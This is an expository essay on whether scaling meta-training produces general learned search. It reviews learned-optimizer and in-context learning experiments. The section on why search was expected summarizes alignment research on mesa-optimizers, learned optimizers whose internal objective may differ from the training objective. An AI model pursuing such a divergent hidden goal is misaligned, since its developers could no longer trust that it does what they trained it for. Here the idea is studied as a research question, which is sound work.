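# Would Broader and Larger Meta-Training Produce General Learned Search?

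## The question and the two readings

Meta-training means training one neural network on many tasks so that it acquires a procedure for learning or optimizing on new ones. The field is also called meta-learning or learning to learn. It has produced networks that learn a new classification task from a few dozen examples, and networks that train other networks. These networks tend to do well on new tasks that resemble their training tasks, but often fail on tasks that differ in ways a person would consider minor.

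In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) to adjust another neural network's weights during training, a job usually done by hand-written rules such as Adam. They trained it only on fitting a classifier of handwritten digits with a single hidden layer of 20 units. It still beat the hand-written rules on classifiers with 40 units and on classifiers with two hidden layers. But it no longer worked when the researchers changed the classifier's activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, from the smooth sigmoid to the kinked ReLU. In *Learning Gradient Descent*, Lv, Jiang and Li (2017) rebuilt the system and measured the failure. With sigmoid units, it reached a lower loss than Adam, 0.24 against 0.31. With ReLU units, its loss was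 1.05 against Adam's 0.28, and with ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, it was 13.51 against 0.26.

The pattern persists. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) cites an evaluation by Ma and colleagues in which several learned optimization methods failed on test problems unlike their training problems, while classical algorithms still performed well.

One reading is that the 2016 training was far too narrow, and that training on thousands of varied problems would have fixed the fault. Another is that the fault lay in how the network took in its gradients, and that more training of the same sort would not have fixed it. It matters which reading holds in general because, if only breadth and size are missing, enough meta-training might produce a network with a general procedure for finding solutions to whatever problem it receives.

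### Two loops

Meta-training has an inner loop, in which an agent adapts to a single task, and an outer loop, which trains how it adapts. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives mazes as an example. An agent trained in one maze learns the way through that maze, but an agent trained on a broad class of mazes (the outer loop) learns a strategy for exploring new ones (the inner loop).

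*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) breaks the outer loop into four repeated steps: clearing the network's memory, drawing a task at random, generating data from it, and changing the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error on those data. The tasks and how often each is drawn make up the meta-training distribution.

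In this setup, the network's weights stay fixed while it works on a new task, and anything it learns about the task is held in its memory or its input. Improving in this way is called in-context learning. A language model does it when it reads three English words with their French translations and then translates a fourth in the same format. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) set a stricter standard in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They count a network as a learning algorithm only if its predictions improve as it sees more examples, and as a general-purpose one only if this happens across a wide range of tasks, including entirely different datasets. A network can fall short by memorizing its training tasks, so that it does well on them from the start and gains nothing from examples. It can also fall short by task identification, where examples help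 only because they reveal which familiar task it has been given. Task identification is easy to miss because it looks just like learning on familiar tasks.

A learned optimizer, such as the 2016 system, is a trained network that computes the weight updates for another model. Each update is θ(t+1) = θ(t) + g(∇f(θ(t)), φ), where θ is the weights of the model being trained, ∇f is the gradient of that model's loss, and φ is the weights of the optimizer network g. The inner loop changes θ and the outer loop changes φ.

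Meta-generalization is how well a meta-trained procedure works on tasks outside its training distribution. Such tasks may differ from the training tasks in scale, length, size, function class or domain, and success on one kind of shift is weak evidence about the others. The term "out-of-distribution" is therefore not very informative unless it comes with the kind of shift.

### Why anyone expected search

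The interest in search comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning one that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and worried that its objective might differ from the training objective. They thought that, of all research at the time, meta-learning came closest to producing a mesa-optimizer.

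*Risks from Learned Optimization* mainly argues for a link between search and the diversity of tasks. The paper measures optimization effort in bits, each of which halves the set of candidate policies. Training can apply P bits to an environment with N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. If training uses f(x) bits to build a searcher that contributes x more bits in every situation, the remaining bits are divided among the N situations. Each situation then receives (P − f(x))/N + x bits, and training should favor the x that maximizes this total.

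For example, if P = 1,000 and f(x) = x² (chosen only for illustration), the best choice with two situations is x = 1, and training supplies nearly all of the 500 bits each situation receives. With 60 situations, the best choice is x = 30, and run-time search supplies 30 of the roughly 32 bits.

As Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, this is a toy model. Its conclusion depends on the assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. Real families of tasks overlap, and a network can exploit the overlap without searching. The paper also lists obstacles that greater diversity would not obviously remove. Training proceeds by small improvements, and part of a search algorithm may bring no improvement, so training may never produce a complete one. Search also requires somewhere to store intermediate results, and any penalty on run time favors doing the computation during training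 instead.

John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) revived the argument with a different emphasis. He argued that training favors compact solutions, and that a single search routine is more compact than a large stock of special-purpose tricks. Search is also recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle can be split into a route to San Francisco or Sacramento and a route from there, so a routine that accepts any start and destination can call itself on each piece. This is a reason to expect training to favor a searcher that takes its goal as an input over one whose goal is built in.

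Ivan Vendrov objected in the comments that training with weight decay favors small weights, which is not the same as favoring short programs. He added that if models had as many spare parameters as the argument requires, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they had managed about a factor of 2 before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of 2 is already a lot of slack. Vendrov still became more inclined to expect learned search, because he was persuaded that there are general methods for producing heuristics. One such method is to drop most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem and use its answer as a guide to the full one.

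### What would count as search

Search means generating or comparing candidate solutions and choosing by how well they meet a goal. It doesn't require listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. In johnswentworth's example, a person planning a trip to the grocery store looks for a free slot in their calendar, then picks a shop near where they will be then, without ever comparing two whole plans.

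General learned search requires more, and three tests define it. The procedure has to work on unrelated problem families, such as route-finding and protein design, accept a new goal at run time, and find better solutions when it gets more run-time computation. A system can pass one test and fail another. A conventional chess engine plays better when given more time, but it cannot schedule a factory. A route-finder accepts any destination, but it works only on problems that someone has turned into a map.

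The alternative to search is an amortized solution, a direct mapping from problem to answer. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes the method as learning to predict solutions by exploiting the structure that similar problems share, and notes that it can run many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem from scratch. *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, contrasts this with direct optimization, which solves each problem afresh. A commenter on the post illustrates the difference with two ways to use a reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers. A developer can have the chatbot write a hundred answers and keep the one with the highest score, which takes extra computation on every question. Or the developer can train the chatbot against those scores beforehand, so that it writes one good answer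 directly. Only the first method has an obvious use for more time when answering.

Good meta-generalization does not by itself show that a network is searching. Genewein and colleagues study networks trained to predict flips of coins whose bias may be anything from 0 to 1. The best possible predictor only has to count heads and flips. After h heads in n flips, it puts the chance of another head at (h + 1)/(n + 2). It adapts quickly to a coin whose exact bias never came up in training, and it does so without comparing candidates.

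The three tests have the advantage that an experimenter can apply them without looking inside the network. Looking inside should in principle answer the question, since Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure (a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything), but it is unclear what to look for. *Searching for Search* concedes that nobody has a clear account of what search is beyond the textbook examples. Oliver Sourbut complained that johnswentworth's definition would include matrix inversion, which solves a least-squares problem without weighing any alternatives. People also disagree about which networks could search at all. The Conjecture post argues that powerful internal search is hard to implement in a fixed number of layers with no looping or branching. One commenter replied that the space of such networks is too rich for that confidence,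 and another that a language model does loop, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input.

### What log loss settles

Theory does give an exact answer to the question of what meta-training aims at, at least for prediction. Suppose each training sequence arises in two stages: chance picks a task v with probability w_v, and the task then generates the data x. The network predicts each next item, and training minimizes its log loss, which is the sum of −log p over the items, where p is the probability that the network gave to the item that actually came. Over all tasks together, the data follow the mixture

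ξ(x) = Σ w_v · v(x),

the weighted sum of what each task would produce. The expected loss of any predictor ρ exceeds that of ξ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ξ and ρ, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and equals zero only when the two agree. So the predictor with the lowest possible loss is ξ itself, as Ortega and colleagues showed.

The formula adapts to the data, though it looks like a fixed average. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives the next-item prediction as an average of the tasks' own predictions, each weighted in proportion to w_v times the probability that task gave to the data so far. These updated weights are the posterior.

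Two coins are enough to illustrate it. One lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, and each supplies half of the training sequences.

| Heads in a row so far | Posterior weight of the 80% coin | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Every head multiplies the odds on the 80% coin by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and every tail divides them by 4. The starting weights also matter. If only 1% of the training sequences had come from the 80% coin, its odds would start at 1 to 99, and it would take four straight heads to make it the likelier coin. Li and Teng prove that when a network only approximates the mixture, the guarantee on a task weakens as the task's weight shrinks.

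Suppose the mixture is tested on a fair coin, which had zero weight in training. After six heads and four tails, the odds favor the 80% coin by 16 to 1, so the predicted probability of heads is 0.76. After four more tails, it falls to 0.24. The prediction keeps fluctuating as long as the flipping continues and never settles at 0.5. The mixture also can't match a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, because its prediction cannot rise above 0.8 however much evidence comes in.

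In that example the theory gives a bad answer, but for inputs that could never occur in training it gives no answer at all. Suppose the only training tasks were the fixed sequences 010101... and 001100..., which both begin with 0. A sequence that begins with 1 has probability zero under the mixture, so the training loss contains no term for it, and two networks that both minimize the loss could continue it in opposite ways. The same is true of inputs longer than any in training. For inputs that are possible but extremely rare, the loss term is so small that a network can get them badly wrong with almost no increase in loss.

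The behavior must then depend on the architecture and the path that training took. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on linear functions from one region of the space of such functions. An exact Bayesian predictor cannot generalize usefully beyond that region. When the region was broad enough, the transformers did better outside it than the Bayesian predictor would have, which was possible only because they had not matched that predictor. Genewein and colleagues expect better models to match it more closely. If they are right, a larger model trained on the same tasks could in principle generalize worse beyond them. The Bayesian result therefore proves neither side of the dispute right.

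### The two readings

On the scale reading, out-of-distribution failures become negligible with more varied tasks, larger models and more compute. On the structural reading, some failures persist at any practical scale unless the architecture, objective or training method changes.

Both readings appear in 2026 work on learned optimizers. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes an optimizer meta-trained on four tiny image-classification tasks, which carries over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed rules do. Its authors believe that large-scale meta-training is crucial for broader generalization, but they also expect a better parameterization, which is a structural change, to help. *Celo2* (2026) leans toward the structural reading. An earlier optimizer, VeLO, used 4,000 TPU-months of meta-training (a TPU is a Google AI chip) and failed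 to generalize to models above 600 million parameters. Celo2, with a simpler, normalized design and an altered training recipe, needed 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training and worked on a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

Either reading could be wrong, but no single result would refute either one. If a model fails at one size, defenders of the scale reading can always ask for more scale. Stronger evidence against that reading would be error on a stated kind of shift that levels off while tasks, model and compute keep growing. The structural reading is wrong about a given failure if scaling up removes it with no change to the architecture, objective or training method. Its defenders could still argue that the scale required is not a "practical scale", so the trend matters here too. Both readings could also be wrong, if some failures persist through every increase in scale and every change of design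 that anyone tries.

Adding the failed cases to the training set may be excellent engineering, but success on them would not then vindicate scale, because they would no longer be out-of-distribution. Goddard and colleagues remark that even trying to train on everything will always leave some novel tasks out.

"Scale" can mean any of four quantities. The first is the number of tasks, which Kirsch and colleagues can raise almost without limit by randomly mixing the pixels of one image dataset and shuffling its labels. The second is breadth, or how much of the task space those tasks cover. Goddard and colleagues vary breadth separately from the number of tasks, since a thousand nearly identical linear functions are many tasks with little breadth. The third is model size, the number of parameters in the meta-trained network. The fourth is training compute, the total calculation spent on training.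 VeLO shows that a great deal of compute does not guarantee generalization to larger problems.

"Structure" covers the objective, the architecture and trainability, which the Bayesian result helps to separate. The objective and the tasks together determine which predictor is ideal. The architecture determines whether any setting of the weights can express that predictor, and trainability is whether training finds such a setting. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the last two as the conditions for Bayes-optimal behavior, calling them realizability and convergence. Model size is hard to classify, because a larger network can also express more.

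The optimizer that failed on ReLU shows how hard it can be to credit a repair to either breadth or architecture alone. Lv and colleagues suspected that it had learned step sizes suited to its one training problem. They illustrate the danger with the function λθ². An optimizer that always steps by the gradient divided by 2λ reaches the minimum in a single move. On a function three times as steep, the same rule overshoots and doubles its distance from the minimum with every step. One remedy is to broaden the training by rescaling the problems at random, so that no fixed step size works. Another is to change the architecture so that it divides each gradient by its typical recent size, as Adam does, and the network never receives the absolute scale. Lv and colleagues did both. They also changed the objective to reward only the final loss of each run, and added simple convex functions to the training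 problems to speed up learning. The loss with ReLU units fell from 1.05 to 0.27, just below Adam's 0.28. When they tested the random rescaling and the new input design separately, the rescaling contributed most, which favors breadth. Yet in runs of 10,000 steps, a hundred times longer than those in its training, the repaired optimizer still fell behind well-tuned hand-written rules.

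## Image classification in context: more tasks and larger models

The 2016 optimizer was trained on a single problem. In 2022, Kirsch and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer, with no built-in learning rule, on anywhere from a few image classification tasks to more than 30 million. This experiment supports the scale reading most directly. The architecture and objective stayed the same, but as the number of tasks and the size of the network increased, the network went from memorizing to learning.

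### One dataset, thousands of tasks

Labeled image datasets are too scarce to supply thousands of tasks, so Kirsch and colleagues made theirs from one dataset, usually MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they drew a random square matrix A and a random reordering ρ of the ten labels. They multiplied each image x, written as a list of pixel values, by A to get Ax, and replaced its label y with ρ(y). Every 7 might look like noise and carry the label 2 in one task, then look like different noise and carry the label 9 in another.

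The scramble destroys the layout of the picture, since neighboring pixels no longer sit together, but it is the same for every image in a task. The entries of A have mean zero and variance 1/N, where N is the number of pixels, so scrambling preserves the squared distance between two images on average. Two similar 7s therefore remain similar, and there is still something to learn.

The transformer reads up to 100 examples from one task and predicts each label before seeing it. Training minimizes

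J(θ) = E[ Σ ℓ( f(D_1, …, D_(j−1), x_j; θ), y_j ) ],

where the sum runs over the positions j, D_1 to D_(j−1) are the labeled examples so far, ℓ is the log loss on a single label, and E averages over tasks. Because every position counts, the loss is lowest for a network that learns the task from as few examples as possible.

### From memorizing to learning

As a baseline, Kirsch and colleagues trained a plain classifier that saw one scrambled image at a time, without any examples. It could only store the tasks in its weights, and the number it could fit grew in proportion to its size. The transformer behaved the same way until its size and the number of training tasks were both large enough. It could then fit a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, including scrambles it had never seen. This took at least 2^13 (8,192) training tasks.

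To find out what the network was doing, they measured how much its accuracy rose between the first and last predictions in a sequence. With few training tasks, accuracy did not rise, because the network had memorized the tasks and could recognize one from a single scrambled image. With more tasks, accuracy rose within the sequence, but only on training tasks, because the network was using the sequence to identify which of them it had been given (task identification). With even more tasks, accuracy also rose on new scrambles and on scrambled pictures of clothing from another dataset, Fashion-MNIST.

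The figure of 8,192 is specific to the setup. In repeated runs with a small transformer on MNIST, some runs found the general solution starting at about 6,000 tasks, while others that differed only in their random seed memorized. Almost none fell between these two outcomes. In another setup, networks still memorized at 16,384 tasks. Kirsch and colleagues tried heavier weight decay on those networks to induce "grokking", a sudden improvement on unseen data long after the training loss has settled, but it did not occur.

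The default transformer was small, with four layers containing about three million weights, by a rough count from its published dimensions. The smaller transformer in the repeated runs used 64 numbers per token instead of 256, and it also generalized. The experiment shows that a network can be too small to learn how to learn, but it provides little evidence about what happens between a million and a trillion parameters.

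*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why a network switches strategies in terms of a trade-off between loss and complexity. A predictor that uses the exact mixture of training tasks has the lowest training loss, but it becomes more complex with every task added. A predictor that uses only the general distribution behind the tasks has a slightly higher loss, but its complexity doesn't grow. Training therefore favors the general predictor when there are many tasks. The paper's model closely matched transformers in three settings, including classification.

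On the same account, a network trained on a moderate number of tasks can drift from generalizing back to memorizing, because longer training lets it learn the complex solution. More compute then makes it worse on new tasks. The time before this happens grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, so adding tasks protects against it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that above a critical task diversity, a network never turns to memorizing. The number of tasks may be a stand-in for another property. For regression, Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that the statistical shape of the training tasks matters more.

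### Transfer to other datasets

Kirsch and colleagues then meta-trained several methods on scrambled MNIST and tested each on other datasets. Each method received 99 labeled examples and predicted the label of the 100th image. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
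| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| VSML, with weight sharing | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% | 17.5% |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Gradient descent from scratch | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| MAML, gradient descent from a learned start | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |

The transformer beat gradient descent on every dataset in the table, although the comparison slightly favors the transformer because gradient descent got only one pass through the examples. Training on digits worked as well for Fashion-MNIST as training on Fashion-MNIST itself, but a transformer trained on Fashion-MNIST learned digits somewhat less well than one trained on digits.

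VSML represents the structural reading. It consists of many copies of one small recurrent network that all share the same weights, so it treats all pixels alike and all labels alike, and reordering them makes no difference. This invariance is built into VSML, while the transformer has to learn it from thousands of shuffled tasks. Changing the number of training tasks hardly affected VSML, which also scored one to six percentage points higher than the transformer on every dataset in the table. Training on many tasks therefore gave the transformer most of the benefit of the built-in symmetry. Whether even more tasks would close the gap is an open question.

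The low scores on photographs are weak evidence of failed generalization, because ninety-nine unprocessed photographs are too few for any of these methods, including gradient descent. When Kirsch and colleagues preprocessed the images with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the transformer reached about 45% on CIFAR-10 with 100 examples, even though all its meta-training had been on digits. The pretrained network supplied information about the visual features of photographs, which the transformer had lacked and could not have gained from more scrambled digits.

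### Memory instead of parameters

The LSTM did badly because it has to fit everything it has learned about a task into a memory of fixed size, here two vectors of 256 numbers each. The default transformer keeps a record of every example it has read. After 100 examples, the keys alone (the part of the record that attention uses to look things up) come to about 100,000 numbers. The number of weights has little to do with the LSTM's poor result, since both models have between three and four million by a rough count from the published settings.

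Kirsch and colleagues tested this by varying the memory size in several architectures, including an LSTM with an enlarged memory and a version of VSML without its symmetries. Memory size predicted performance better than parameter count. Architectures with equally large memories performed about equally well, even when their parameter counts were very different.

That complicates the interpretation based on scale but doesn't refute it, because memory can grow too. How many extra weights this requires depends on the architecture. Doubling the length of an LSTM's hidden vector roughly quadruples the weights that connect it to itself, and Kirsch and colleagues found larger LSTMs harder to train. A transformer's memory grows with every example it processes and needs almost no extra weights.

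A large memory isn't enough either. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, studied state space models, which process long sequences efficiently with a fixed-size memory. A gate makes old contents fade, so after Δ steps a fraction α = exp(−Δ·e^λ) of an example remains, where λ sets the strength of the gate. In their test, each of P items has a usual label, which is flipped with probability ε each time the item appears in the input, and the network must report the label as shown. A network that memorizes the usual labels is right 1 − ε of the time. At the start of training, the network learns to look up the label in the input faster than it memorizes the usual labels only if α exceeds about √((1 − 2ε)/P).

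With 100 items and 10% flips, that threshold is about 0.09. Suppose e^λ is 0.1. An example ten steps back keeps 37% of its strength, and the network starts learning to look it up. An example 50 steps back keeps 0.7%, and the network starts by memorizing. It eventually learns to look it up too, but the delay can grow exponentially with the distance, so the problem is trainability. Starting with a weaker gate shortens the delay but worsens performance on long inputs, where irrelevant examples accumulate in memory.

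### More tasks, longer stalls

When Kirsch and colleagues trained a network on 65,536 tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply. During the stall, the network learned small quirks of the training tasks and became slightly worse on new ones. More tasks made the stall longer, possibly because they hindered this early memorizing. When training stopped at 50,000 steps, only networks trained with large batches and enough tasks, but not too many, generalized. Adding tasks without changing anything else could therefore make generalization disappear.

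Larger batches shortened the stall, but the network then had to process more tasks in total before escaping it. Adjusting how the Adam optimizer handles very small gradients more than halved the stall. Making the training less varied worked best. When Kirsch and colleagues kept the order of the labels fixed in part of every batch, the stall vanished, and the network went smoothly from memorizing to learning. Their transfer experiments used such a mix, with 90% of the label orders fixed. The frequency of each task mattered here, as well as the number of tasks.

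Adding different kinds of task has the opposite effect from adding more tasks of the same kind. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on six families of functions, separately and together, with the same total amount of data per step. A transformer trained only on linear regression took 35,600 steps to leave its plateau, but adding the other five families cut this to 1,900. In another family, sparse parity, the answer is the product of two out of ten inputs, each +1 or −1. A transformer trained only on sparse parity was still on its plateau after a million steps, while one trained on all six families left the sparse parity plateau after 2,300.

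Kim and colleagues suggest that the families share some structure that is hard to learn from any one of them. In support, they found that a network that had just left the plateau on one task quickly learned another. They could not identify the shared structure. They tested the obvious candidate, a circuit for looking up earlier items in the input, but it gave no significant head start. One task, built from random automata, sped up learning on the others but was itself learned as slowly as before. Even so, the work is some of the best evidence for breadth, since it suggests that variety makes learning procedures easier to find as well as more general.

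### Real images

Scrambled digits provide very many tasks but little breadth. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) used 30 real image datasets from ten domains, such as plant diseases, vehicles and microscopy. They trained on nine domains and tested on the tenth. Increasing the number of training datasets from 9 to 18 and then 27 raised accuracy in every held-out domain, though only modestly in microscopy, manufacturing and printed characters.

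To find out whether the gain came from more classes or more images, they trained on three versions of the collection and tested on outside datasets. Each test task had five classes with five examples each, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

| Test dataset | Few classes | Many classes | Many classes, more images of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS (everyday objects) | 60.5% | 79.0% | 76.3% |
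| CUB (birds) | 62.2% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| Aircraft | 29.3% | 39.7% | 40.9% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 63.7% | 78.4% | 79.3% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 25.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% |

Braccaioli and colleagues conclude that the variety of classes matters more than the number of images. The first step in the table increases both, because the number of images per class stays the same. The second step adds only images, and accuracy hardly changes. Training on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, gave 79.6% accuracy on birds and only 56.7% on satellite images.

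These results support breadth, but with a large reservation. The transformer received features from a network already trained on ImageNet rather than raw pixels, so a "new" domain was new only to the part that learns from examples. The ranking of the training sets stayed the same with another feature extractor, CLIP, but CLIP was also trained on a very large set of images.

Without pretrained features, a transformer can fail to learn from examples in context when the images are natural. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, trained a transformer from scratch on sequences of images and labels. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, it learned better from examples as they raised the number of classes from 200 to 1,600. On three datasets of natural images and textures, it did not learn from examples until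 they included an exact copy of the query image among them.

Their explanation is that the network needs two parts, one that finds the example most similar to the query and one that connects each example with its label. Neither part lowers the loss without the other, so training doesn't push the network to develop either one first. When the examples include an exact copy of the query, matching becomes trivial and the second part can form. Hubinger and colleagues had listed a similar obstacle for search, where a partly built algorithm may bring no improvement. In this case, changing the training sequences solved the problem without any increase in scale.

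Bratulić and colleagues also give reason to doubt that extra classes help by adding variety. When they mislabeled the query class in 20% of sequences, the transformer learned from examples in context with only 200 classes, where it had previously failed. The mislabeling added no variety but made memorizing less useful, and extra classes may help for the same reason.

Kirsch and colleagues called better ways of generating tasks an important next step, and two later projects have tried some. *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces plain random scrambling with a more structured kind, which improved performance on new tasks in several simple control and memory problems. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) uses CLIP to extract thousands of visual concepts and turns each one into a task of judging which images show it.

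### From classification to search

Scale enabled the transformer of Kirsch and colleagues to learn new tasks from examples, but it fails the three tests for search. First, all its tasks belong to one problem family, the classification of vectors of a fixed size into a fixed set of labels. Second, the goal is always to predict the next label, even though the labels change their meaning from task to task. Third, accuracy improves with more examples, but those examples supply more information. When the examples stay the same, the network cannot do more computation on a hard image.

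Finding the earlier examples closest to the query and copying their label might be enough to solve all 30 million tasks. This rule works under every scramble because scrambling roughly preserves distances. It would also explain why the transformer did well on digits, where images of the same class tend to have similar pixels, and poorly on photographs, where they often don't. This is a conjecture, since Kirsch and colleagues did not establish which rule their network uses, but Bratulić and colleagues did find a match-and-copy mechanism in theirs. Such a mechanism faintly resembles search because it compares things, but it compares given examples by a fixed measure of similarity. It cannot take on a new goal or propose a solution it hasn't been shown.

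In *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?*, Halady, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a wider range of visual tasks. They gave each model a pair of images demonstrating an operation, such as removing noise or marking edges, and asked it to do the same to a new image. Across 106 combinations of task and dataset, most of the models behaved as if they were selecting one of their training tasks. This is task identification, the middle phase that Kirsch and colleagues had found on scrambled digits. For example, when asked to remove noise from dark medical scans, a model called Painter brightened them instead, because brightening dark images was among its training tasks. No model could rotate an image by 90 degrees, and only one was consistently better at mirroring an image than a baseline that copies the example's output.

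The largest of the six, with seven billion parameters and training data from 50 datasets, came second overall. The method that came first had no meta-training. It modifies the attention of an existing image generator to match the new image with the example. That result seems to favor built-in structure, while the success of the model that managed the mirroring seems to favor training. That model had trained on a disorderly collection of figures from computer vision papers, whereas most of its rivals had trained on neatly arranged examples. Halady and colleagues think the disorder forced it to learn how the images in a figure relate to one another, while neat examples let a model succeed just by recognizing the task. The six models differ in too many ways to settle the question, and all of them are small by 2026 standards.

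## Regression in context: a threshold of variety and a limit set by architecture

The image models' failures are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly which rule the models learned. Regression, the prediction of a number from other numbers, avoids this problem for simple families of functions because statisticians know the best method. A researcher can run that method on the same examples as a network and see where the network's answers go wrong.

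Most of the experiments use linear functions. A task is a hidden list of D coefficients, w. The network reads a series of examples, each with an input x (D random numbers) and a label y = w·x, sometimes with noise added. It then predicts the label of a new input.

### How many tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked how many tasks a transformer must train on before it can solve new ones. They drew M coefficient vectors from a Gaussian distribution, trained the transformer only on those, with fresh examples every time, and compared it with two ideal predictors.

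The first is the Bayesian mixture of the M training tasks, which here estimates w as a weighted average of the training vectors. The second is ridge regression, the best predictor when w can be any vector from the Gaussian. Its estimate is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs, y the labels, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares pulled slightly toward zero.

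An example with one coefficient shows how differently the mixture and ridge regression treat a new task. Suppose the training tasks are lines with slopes 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the new line has a slope of 0.4. Once the squared inputs add up to 5, the mixture favors slope 1 over slope −1 by about 9 million to 1, leaving aside the noise in the particular labels. It therefore predicts with a slope of almost exactly 1, and more examples only move that slope closer to 1. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.38 from the same examples.

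With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the mixture and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved away from the mixture and toward ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by increasing the amount of training data without adding tasks. Below the threshold, the extra data brought the transformer closer to the mixture and further from ridge regression. Above it, the transformer moved closer to ridge regression as data increased, even though the training tasks were still the same limited set.

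| Transformer | Coefficients per task | Threshold (number of training tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, width 64 | 8 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| 8 layers, width 128 | 8 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 8 | about 16,000 |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 16 | about 33,000 |
| 12 layers, width 256 | 32 | about 66,000 |

Above the threshold, the transformer succeeds on new tasks because it departs from the mixture, which has a lower training loss but can only blend the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues also compared it with a smoothed mixture, in which they replaced each training task with a small Gaussian around it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better from 8,192 tasks upward, which suggests that it isn't just blending imprecisely stored training tasks. The threshold stayed in place when they trained the smallest model four times as long, so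 it did not come from stopping training too early.

The last three rows of the table are the strongest evidence here for the scale reading. Going from 8 coefficients to 32 multiplied the threshold by only about four, while the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible vectors grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. Making the smallest transformer deeper or wider, however, raised its threshold, presumably because a larger network can memorize more tasks, although widening the 8-layer model had no effect. A bigger model trained on the same tasks can therefore be worse at new ones, so the scale reading depends on the supply of tasks growing along with the model.

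Training on more tasks can also increase error. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer. In one of their examples, the training tasks vary a lot in some directions and little in others. Adding training tasks reduces the error if the test tasks resemble them, but if the two are poorly aligned, the error can rise with every task added, probably because the network learns more precisely which directions it can ignore.

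### How broad

Raventós and colleagues drew their "new" tasks from the same Gaussian as the training tasks, so their threshold concerns the number of tasks and leaves open whether a network can handle tasks from a region excluded from training. Goddard and colleagues addressed that question with an experiment on spherical caps. Every task is a vector of length one, so the tasks form the surface of a sphere, usually in ten dimensions. The training tasks come from a cap, which contains every vector within some angle of a fixed direction. An angle of 90 degrees gives half the sphere, and 180 degrees gives all of it. Goddard and colleagues trained twelve transformers on caps of increasing size and tested each one on tasks from the whole sphere.

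Transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well inside their cap and worse outside. Those trained on wider caps did equally well everywhere, including on tasks pointing directly opposite the cap's center. Noise in the labels moved the transition to about 135 degrees. Reducing the transformer's depth from ten layers to three or two did not move it, and neither did changing the number of dimensions.

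This is good evidence that breadth can produce transfer without a change in architecture. But a 120-degree threshold covers most of the sphere, 75% of it in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The region left out is small, though it contains the tasks most unlike the training tasks. The threshold angle stays the same across dimensions while the share covered changes, so the share cannot be what determines whether transfer occurs.

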